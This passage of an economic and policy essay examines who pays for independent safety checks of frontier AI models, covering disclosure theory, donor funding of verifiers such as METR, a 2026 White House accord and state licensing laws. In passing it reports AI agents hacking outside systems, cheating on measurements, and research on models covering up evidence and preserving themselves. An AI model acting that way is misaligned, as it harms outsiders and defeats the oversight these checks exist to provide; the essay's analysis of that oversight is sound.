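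If no developer gets a check, every model sells for the average, 50. A developer whose model is worth 90 can earn 40 more by proving it, and every other developer above 50 also gains from a check. Once they have all published reports, buyers know that a model without one is worth between 0 and 50, and they will pay only 25 for it. Developers between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing too, which lowers the price of an unchecked model to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from a check.

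The argument doesn't depend on laws or donors, except that someone has to punish fraud. It also looks promising for the largest AI developers because they can easily afford a check. The $400,000 in credits that METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Delaying a release, showing secrets to outsiders and risking an embarrassing result are probably larger burdens for a developer than the price.

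### What changes when a check has a cost

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied a version in which disclosure is costly. Let a check cost c, in the same units as quality, and let t be the quality at which a developer is indifferent between buying a check and staying silent. Buyers know that unchecked models lie between 0 and t, so they pay t/2 for one. A developer at t gets t − c with a check and t/2 without, which means that

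t − c = t/2, and so t = 2c.

If a check costs 10, the 20% of developers below 20 stay unchecked. If it costs 40, 80% stay unchecked. If it costs 50 or more, nobody buys one.

Jovanovic concluded that the market supplies too many checks, whether or not the information has any value beyond its private value, and that the best policy would be to subsidise sales without disclosure. The table shows how the market can supply too many when a check costs 10.

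| Quality of the developer's model | What it earns if checks don't exist | What it earns if a check costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 (unchecked) |
| 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 50 | 80 |

Developers between 20 and 60 pay for a check but earn less than they would if no checks existed. They pay because they would now earn even less without one. Average earnings fall from 50 to 42, and the difference of 8 is what the checks cost. Buyers do no better on average, because they paid a fair price for the average model before and now pay a fair price for each model. In this example, the checks only move money from worse developers to better ones and don't make any model safer.

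That last feature fits AI poorly, because a check may lead a developer to fix a fault or a customer not to connect the model to anything important. If checks prevent harm in these ways, the unchecked 20% matter a great deal, because they are the least safe models on the market. *Forcing Firms to Talk* analyses disclosure that has both private and social value, and lets each firm choose how precise to be. In that model, voluntary disclosure is often inefficient, and requiring a minimum level of precision sometimes helps. Jovanovic himself advised caution about his result, which seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality.

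The calculation also assumes that buyers care about all the harm a model might do. A bank suffers if its AI model leaks customers' data, but it bears hardly any of the damage if a stranger uses the same model to attack a power grid. Suppose that buyers care about only a quarter of the harm, so that a model of quality q sells for q/4 when buyers know its quality. The condition becomes

t/4 − 10 = t/8, and so t = 80.

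With the same check at the same price, 80% of developers now go unchecked instead of 20%. If it cost 12.5 or more, no developer would buy it. The argument from self-interest is therefore much stronger for checks of reliability and data protection than for checks of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Do people read silence as bad news?

Unravelling also depends on buyers being suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show it to a second player, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If the theory were right, every sender with a 2 or higher would reveal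 it, and receivers would take silence to mean a 1.

Senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld a number, so withholding a low one was often sensible. Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among receivers who did not get repeated feedback on their guesses.

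Far fewer developers would pay for checks if buyers were trusting. If buyers assume that an unchecked model is average and pay 50 for it, a check costing 10 is worthwhile only for developers whose models are worth more than 60. Three times as many developers skip the check as when buyers are fully suspicious, and their models are worth only 30 on average. Purchasing departments are probably harder to fool than players in a laboratory, though the many people who use a chatbot at home may not be. The point about feedback seems more troubling for AI, because a customer soon finds out if a model writes bad code but could use one for years without learning that its safeguards against a rare disaster don't work.

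For the argument to hold, buyers must also know whether a developer has a report to hide. Suppose checks are free, but only half of developers have had one and buyers can't tell which half. A developer with a bad report can then pass for one with no report. If quality is spread evenly as before, a developer does better by hiding any result below about 41. AI developers can similarly commission confidential checks and decide which ones to mention in a system card.

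Real checks are also much less exact than the check in the theory. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, and buyers cannot use such results to rank developers finely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. A safe developer can earn less from publishing a report when buyers learn less from it.

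### Two rivals test each other

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests that each had run on the other's models earlier that summer. No law required the tests, and neither company hired the other. Each used its own staff and gave its rival API access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and trying to preserve themselves. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's, and they declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke false statements. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini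 at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their safeguards.

The swap, in which each company tested the other's models, is good evidence that developers will do some checking without being forced to, since it happened almost a year before the hacking incidents of July 2026. A swap also avoids free riding between the two companies, because each has to test its rival's models to have its own tested. But the models were already on sale, so neither company risked having to postpone a release. The testers' motives are also unclear. A competitor would like to find faults, but it has a reason to report them gently when its rival is testing its own models in return.

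### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies publicly promised to bring in outside checkers. President Trump signed the accord alongside four chief executives: Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also signed. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. If customers took silence as a bad sign, both companies should have expected to lose business by staying out.

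The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies commit to four layers of control. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, assign an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".

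Checking that a company's controls work as intended is a narrower task than checking a safety claim. An auditor could truthfully report that the controls work as intended even if the company had set them too loosely or underestimated what its model can do.

The companies have considerable freedom to choose their auditors. Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also says that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The Cato Institute considers this freedom an advantage, because developers can pick the auditor they prefer without waiting for a government to license one.

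The auditor clause doesn't mention payment either. A charity or a common fund could in principle pay, but later statements suggest that each company will pay for its own auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after officials met the six companies on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December. In this arrangement, known as developer-pays, the company under examination chooses its verifier and pays the fee. The findings go to the board committee, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish them. If the findings stay with the committee, customers and insurers will get little of the benefit.

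Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also odd, because the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after they are supposed to have hired the auditors who will examine them.

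Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could still punish a company that breaks a public promise. The threat of punishment would help with the weakest assumption in Jovanovic's model by deterring companies from misleading buyers. It would be much less effective against a company that did little to keep a vague promise, and it would not apply to a new developer that had never signed the accord.

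The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could keep any of them from settling for a weak audit just because the others did. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

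### Interest or pressure?

The accord seems to have begun with the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before the signing. Stan cites reports that Zuckerberg then drafted the accord. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that developers had wanted outside assessors for some time, while administration officials distrusted the best-qualified groups because of their perceived ideology. Several signatories had already committed to using outside assessors. Companies don't usually lobby a reluctant government for something they see only as a burden, so these developers probably expected some benefit from the checks.

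Even so, a company can volunteer for a mild obligation to avoid a stricter one. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules at a time when more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who favoured stricter limits on AI. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked several outside systems, including an Australian government website. Crowell & Moring list other pressures, including an Illinois law requiring safety audits, a bill in Congress that includes independent evaluation, and investigations by state and federal authorities. After a series of incidents involving their own systems, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were expanding their work with outside evaluators and planned to place some inside the companies.

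Incidents and threats of penalties can have the same effect on how many developers buy checks, which makes it hard to separate self-interest from pressure. Suppose a check costs 10, buyers care about a quarter of the harm and 80% of developers stay unchecked. If an accident frightens buyers into caring about half of the harm, the unchecked share falls to 40%. It also falls to 40% if buyers don't change but each unchecked developer expects to lose 5 to a fine or a hostile investigation. The number of checks alone would not show which had happened. The difference would show up later, because developers who bought checks to avoid a penalty would stop once they no longer expected one.

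A developer that wants to convince sceptical customers should be willing to give a verifier enough time, whereas one that mainly wants to mention an outside test can make do with a short visit. NPR describes a disclosure in which SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, said it got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, instead of the agreed five. A standard that several verifiers have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. These are a few cases from a hurried industry, but they suggest that developers don't yet expect customers to penalise them for a shallow check.

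Self-interest probably explains why developers paid for some outside checks before anyone required them to, as in the cross-tests of 2025. The expansion in autumn 2026 looks more like a response to pressure, and it may depend on that pressure continuing. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the danger, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. His objection fits the calculation in which buyers care about only part of the harm.

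The government has not ruled out going further. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said in October that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to verify and enforce compliance. The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027, so companies will have to choose their auditors before they know how serious the threat of government enforcement is.

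## The case for donors and taxpayers paying

A developer has little reason to buy a check on harms that would never affect its customers, so the money has to come from somewhere other than sales. A charity can start paying before any law exists, and it can fund research that no company would commission. A government can spread the cost over everyone who benefits, keep paying for decades and, if it has the right law, order a developer to cooperate.

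### How far donations have gone

METR is an example of a verifier that runs on donations. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax filing reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. On 14 August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, more than five times its 2024 contributions in half the time.

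Donors have promised METR $71 million, but they may pay it over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* turns the $71 million into $142 million a year, which assumes that METR would raise as much again in the next six months. If donors pay the $71 million over three years, METR will get about $24 million a year, still almost three times what it spent in 2024.

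METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that provided METR's first large grant. This doesn't fit the simplest free-rider model, in which one party pays and the rest wait. But the donors may still give too little, and because the list has no amounts, an outsider can't tell whether METR depends heavily on one or two of them.

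METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule covers donors' employment but not their shareholdings. As worded, it would stop a junior engineer at Anthropic from giving $50 but allow a gift from a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares.

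METR does accept free model credits, which it describes as significant and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation alone were worth about $400,000 at customer prices, or 5% of METR's total spending in 2024. So donors pay the salaries, but developers supply much of the computing and control access to unreleased models. Developers could withdraw either.

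A verifier funded by donors can choose its own questions. In July 2026 METR published a guide to what outside investigators would need after an AI agent misbehaves, and in October it published an article on how AI systems could cover up the evidence. Work like this helps every developer a little, so no single developer has much reason to commission it.

### A small number of donors

Critics of this arrangement worry that it has so few large donors. The biggest are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the recommendations of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025). *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article, estimates that the couple has given about $336 million for AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding.

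The estimate is shaky, because the article also gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2011, whereas Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's donations at more than $4 billion. AI safety research covers much more than verification, so the couple's share of the money for checks could be quite different. But Coefficient Giving evidently agrees that there is a problem, since it published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

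The newsletter's main example of fragile funding is Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three investigators in the Hugging Face case. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* confirm both figures, but the drop looks less alarming when compared with earlier years.

| Year | Contributions to Redwood | Redwood's spending |
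|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million |
| 2023 | $9.4 million | $12.6 million |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $2.9 million |

Over the four years, Redwood received about $35 million and spent about $31 million. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $6.5 million, enough for two more years at its 2024 rate of spending. American charities often record a grant in the year a donor promises it, even if the money is meant to last longer, so their reported income may fall from one year to the next even if no donor has changed their mind.

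Redwood shrank, and its payroll fell from about $3.3 million to $0.7 million. But the filings list four technical staff as leaving between June and November 2023, before the year in which contributions disappeared, so donors may have stopped giving because Redwood needed less. The years also aren't fully comparable, because in 2022 Redwood employed a head of operations for Constellation, a shared workspace, and some of its earlier spending may have gone there. The filings are good evidence that a verifier's income can be very uneven, but they don't explain why contributions disappeared, so they only weakly support the claim that donors abandoned Redwood.

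Having more donors makes a verifier's funding more secure only if they decide separately. Suppose each donor has a 20% chance of stopping in any year. A verifier with one donor then has a 20% chance of losing all its funding that year. With five equal donors who decide independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is about 1 in 3,000. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is 20% again.

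Coefficient Giving now offers free advice to other wealthy people. According to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*, outside donors had already given more than $300 million on its recommendation, mostly for global health. This advice brings in more money, but a project that Coefficient Giving's staff dislike may do badly with all of these donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, whose request for $1 million Coefficient Giving declined. He described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant is not a neutral source, but METR's longer list of supporters suggests that a well-known verifier can avoid depending on one funder more easily than a new one can.

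### The dispute over Anthropic shares

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, who work for a verifier but sit inside the developer with nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic also announced an eight-week embedding agreement with METR. On 14 September Bass (2026), a Substack writer, alleged in a post on X that METR depended on Anthropic's financial success and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos reported that the post had drawn nearly five million views, but said it had not evaluated whether the claims were true.

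Bass says that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they are now worth more than $7.7 billion and make up most of the portfolio, and that Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network of safety groups that includes METR. Bass argues that these groups would lose their income if Anthropic failed, so METR can't risk harming it. Bass calls on Congress to investigate, adding that the same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, which creates demand for METR's services.

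Forbes India reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and that he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said they did this so that any large return would go to charity, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". In response to the allegations, Moskovitz said that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit.

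The stake's value is much less certain. Forbes estimated it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the stake would be worth at most $7.7 billion, which Bass presents as the minimum. Good Ventures' latest filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but groups its private investments without naming Anthropic. If that total included the stake at about $500 million and nothing else changed, a $7.7 billion stake would make up about 45% of the portfolio. The share could well be more than half now, because KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion when the company went public in November.

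Bass's case is weakest on the link from the foundation to METR. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, although it says there are many others. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which criticizes the funding system, says that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR then deliberately moved away from that source. According to its conflict policy, METR has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Some Good Ventures money could still reach METR through a pooled fund, but that would be very different from METR being on the foundation's payroll.

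The personal ties are easier to document. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky*, which predates that move, lists him as an unpaid adviser and discloses the marriage. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied to Bass that the Anthropic shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. That is correct, as far as anyone has shown, but the conflict remains because Coefficient Giving recommends how to spend the fortune that includes those shares.

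Suppose a foundation has half its wealth in one developer's shares and gives a verifier $5 million a year. If a damning report lowers the share price by 10%, the foundation loses 5% of its wealth. If it then cuts every grant in proportion, the verifier loses $250,000, which is unpleasant but survivable. A foundation with $7.7 billion in the shares would lose $770 million. The donor therefore has much more reason to mind the report than the verifier does, and the more realistic danger is that the donor will favour verifiers whose work it finds comfortable. Nobody in this dispute has produced evidence that any donor has done so.

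Bass may also have picked the wrong investor. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led the same 2021 funding round for Anthropic, is a backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR's own page lists donations recommended by that fund, though without an amount.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a more careful version of the complaint. He looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, and finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that start evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" as the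 intermediary.

The comparison is a good argument against the idea that passing money through a charity is enough to make a check independent, but it is harder to turn into a rule. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and a foundation with a broad portfolio of American companies may soon hold some without having chosen them. A ban on donors with any AI shares would exclude much of organised philanthropy, so a workable rule probably needs a threshold, such as 5% of a donor's assets, and published amounts so that others can check it.

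The problem will grow. KSL reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that many employees will be able to sell or give away most of their shares from next spring. Under its rule, METR would refuse money from the founders and employees while they work at Anthropic. Verifiers with less money may find it harder to refuse such donations.

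### What governments can add

Taxes solve the problem of donors waiting for one another to pay, because people within a country can't opt out. They also draw on a much larger base than a few donors' fortunes. Governments started with modest sums. In April 2023 Britain announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In March 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

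A government's powers may matter more than its budget because governments, unlike charities, can fine developers that refuse access to their models. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

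In June 2026 the White House used a blunter kind of power when it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" for a time. The delay was reportedly meant partly to give officials time to finish building their system for testing models. The decision reportedly came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, so the government's own testing centre didn't hold the power to delay the release.

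A government can also fund a private verifier instead of doing the testing itself. The British institute is one of METR's funders, and METR has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Both payments are a small part of METR's income, and METR itself describes the EU payment that way.

### Which checks should public bodies do themselves?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine existing auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They split each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part.

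The argument starts with how critical an audit is, which means whether a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, checking is expensive, or the auditor has to see sensitive information. The nine cases suggest that public bodies do more of the work when these conditions hold. American officials are heavily involved in all three parts of an aviation audit. For radio devices such as phones, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors.

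If an audit isn't critical, efficiency matters more, and the choice depends on who already has the staff, skills and access. A large market with many products favours private firms, because a public body couldn't test everything. The last step is to pick an auditor with the qualities that the first two steps call for. An auditor chosen by the company being audited is suitable only when the risks are well understood and the test is standard.

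For AI, Stein and colleagues therefore divide the work by type of test. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should be directly involved in tests that could reveal how to build a weapon or that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle standard question-and-answer tests, most security audits, and audits of how a company manages risk. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for this work with a mix of public money and industry fees.

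The division seems sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues assumed that a system is effective when the type of auditor suits the conditions, and described which types go with which conditions. They did not measure whether any of the nine systems works well. A government that copied the pattern would be following common practice, which may or may not be effective.

The same comparison gives an estimate of how many people a public body would need. The estimate is based on the number of government staff who work on audits in each industry, adjusted to fit an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, roughly its size in the United States in 2024.

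| Audit system in the United States | Government audit staff | Adjusted to the size of the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Company accounts | fewer than 30 | fewer than 30 |

They conclude that a public body would need hundreds of audit staff if AI stays as risky and as concentrated in a few companies as the more critical industries. They call the numbers rough, and the nuclear row shows why, since adjustment turns 40 actual people into as many as 2,000. Adjusting by revenue is also questionable, because AI revenue could quadruple without any increase in the number of models to test.

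A public body with 300 staff might cost about $120 million a year, judging by METR's accounts. Paying each person $200,000, which is within the range METR paid its senior staff in 2024, would come to $60 million, and salaries made up half of METR's spending. The total would be higher if the body had to buy its own computing. Few charities could commit to that much indefinitely, but it is a small sum for a large country's government.

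### Capacity, politics and secrecy

Governments may struggle to spend the money well. Hashim notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in a related field, and governments face the same competition for staff. Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as inflexible and suggest that these bodies keep a list of approved outside experts to call on when several models need checking at once. Even with such a list, governments would need enough skilled staff of their own to know when an expert was wrong.

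Political pressure is harder to plan for. An administration that wants its country's companies to beat China's may resist a bad report about them, while one that has quarrelled with a developer may be too eager for one. Hashim supports the government's decision to act on GPT-5.6 but complains that the government had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. Without such a standard, a developer can't tell whether the government acted because of test results or because of a political dispute. Officials can also criticize the outside verifiers. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

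These risks are a reason to keep donors involved after governments start paying. A charity can continue to fund checks that an administration has lost interest in, and a public body can check a developer whose shareholders include the main charities. Neither funder has to be fully independent, as long as the two depend on different people.

The need for secrecy partly favors public bodies. A test that shows how a model could help build a biological weapon shouldn't be published, and public staff can hold security clearances. But insurers, hospitals and foreign governments can't use a secret result, so it protects them only if the government persuades or forces the developer to fix the fault. Taxpayers would also be paying for checks whose quality they couldn't judge, and a body that never publishes is easy to cut because few voters would notice the loss.

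### One country pays and the others read the results

A tax can stop free riding inside a country but not between countries. British taxpayers paid for Inspect, a set of software tools that Britain's institute built for evaluating models, and anyone in the world can use it. If the United States publishes a thorough check of an American model, Brazil and Japan can use the results for free, so each has less reason to pay for its own check.

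A country may still pay if its own stake is large enough. Suppose a programme of published checks costs $100 million a year and is worth $120 million to one large country and $150 million to all the others combined. The large country gains $20 million by paying for everything. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful state that acts this way may set standards that mainly serve its own interests. Now suppose a second programme would cost another $100 million and be worth $60 million to the large country and $90 million to the others combined. The world would gain $50 million from it, but no country would pay for it alone, because it costs more than it is worth to any one of them.

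Rivalry between states complicates this, because safety work can reveal how to make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues point out that countries may keep their testing tools private to stay ahead, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. If publishing the first programme's results would help a rival enough to cost the large country $30 million, its $20 million gain becomes a $10 million loss, so it will run the checks but keep the results private.

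The large country could also share the results privately with allies in return for money. Economists call something a club good if many can use it at once but its owner can exclude others, as with a satellite network. If allies paid $40 million towards the checks and nothing leaked, the large country would come out $60 million ahead. Secrecy would solve the free-rider problem by letting the country charge for access. But countries outside the club would get nothing, and they are likely to be the ones that use AI systems built elsewhere and are least able to test them.

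Countries that rely on checks others pay for are free riders only in a loose sense. A small state could offer to pay for its own check, but a developer on another continent has little reason to show it an unreleased model. The EU can insist because its market is large, and the United States can because the companies are on its territory. Most other governments have neither advantage, so asking each of them to run its own checks would produce shallow checks or none.

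International statements have begun to treat checking as a shared concern. Blomquist and colleagues describe a 2024 statement from a meeting of scientists in Venice as presenting safety protocols and ways of verifying them as benefits for everyone. Agreeing on who pays is much harder. In nuclear power, aviation and food, they find that safety rules usually began in single countries or regions, often after an accident, and became international later. They think AI could follow the same route, with international checks built on national ones. That favours starting with the governments willing to pay now, though a model released in one country can be used in many others the same day, before their governments have reached any agreement.

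## The case for requiring developers to hire licensed verifiers

A government can also make each developer pay to have its models checked. Under most such plans, officials license private verifiers and every large developer has to hire one. Several American laws and bills call these verifiers "independent verification organizations".

### Why a rival can't gain by skipping the check

Suppose two developers each sell a million subscriptions a year, and a thorough check costs $20 million, including the cost of delaying a release. A developer that buys the check has to charge $20 more per subscription to recover the money. If checks are voluntary, its rival can skip one and charge $20 less. A legal requirement removes that advantage by raising both companies' costs equally. It also keeps either company from waiting for the other to pay, because a check of one company's models doesn't satisfy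 the other's legal duty.

A requirement to hire a verifier works only if the penalty for skipping the check is larger than the saving. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026, would fine the largest developers up to $1 million for each day they went without a verifier. At the maximum rate, a developer that skipped the $20 million check would lose its saving in 20 days.

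Developers that already buy checks stand to gain from such a law because their competitors would have to pay for checks too. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported an Illinois bill requiring annual audits. It also quotes Dario Amodei's proposal to require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain size. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement, though the company called California's new laws a step in the right direction.

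A mandate can't stop companies it doesn't cover from undercutting those it does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs a licensed verifier only if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A developer with $4 billion in revenue could avoid the expense of a verifier, though it would still need a simpler annual audit if it had spent at least $1 billion.

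Developers can also free ride under a mandate by skimping on the quality of the check. The public and rivals share the benefit of a more thorough check, so each developer has a reason to buy the cheapest one that officials will accept. A mandate ensures that every covered developer pays for something, but how much the public benefits depends on what the law counts as a check and on who enforces it.

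### Regulatory markets

The best-known design for such a system is the regulatory market, proposed by Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the summary in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), the government sets targets and requires AI companies to hire private regulators, who show whether the companies meet those targets. The government licenses these regulators, and they compete for clients. They may have more power than an ordinary auditor, including the power to fine a company or revoke its permission to operate.

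Under the proposal, the government decides how much risk is acceptable, and private regulators work out how to measure and reduce it. Officials answer to voters but often lack the skill to write technical rules that stay useful as AI changes. Private regulators can hire specialists, and one that finds a cheaper or more accurate way to detect danger should win more clients.

Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, promotes a voluntary version of licensed verification. The state sets safety goals, and approved verifiers develop the technical criteria and assess products against them. Companies that choose to take part and pass get a seal of approval and evidence they can use in court. Hadfield endorsed Connecticut's version, describing it as "government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether those outcomes are met".

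The difference that matters most for free riding is that a regulatory market requires every company to buy oversight, while Fathom's version lets a developer skip the check and undercut a rival that bought one. A developer there has reason to buy a check only if the seal and the legal evidence are worth more to it than the check costs. A second difference, which Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, is that Fathom's verifiers can penalize a developer only by withdrawing their approval, which would lose them a paying client.

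### What the laws require

American legislators have mostly chosen the voluntary version so far. In all four arrangements below, the developer picks its own verifier.

| Law or bill | Must developers have a check? | Who pays | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | No | The developer may, at market rates | No set penalty, though a court can consider the audit |
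| Connecticut's pilot (law) | No | Presumably the developer | The model gets no approval, so the developer has no approval to show in court |
| Illinois's SB 315 (law) | Yes, every year, if revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer, which hires the auditor | The developer publishes a summary, and state officials can see the report |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, above the thresholds for revenue and spending | The developer, which hires the verifier | The developer has to respond, and officials can stop a model in an emergency |

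Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. They create rules for a profession of AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verifiers. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to engage a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in the state. A verifier may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, also calls the framework voluntary.

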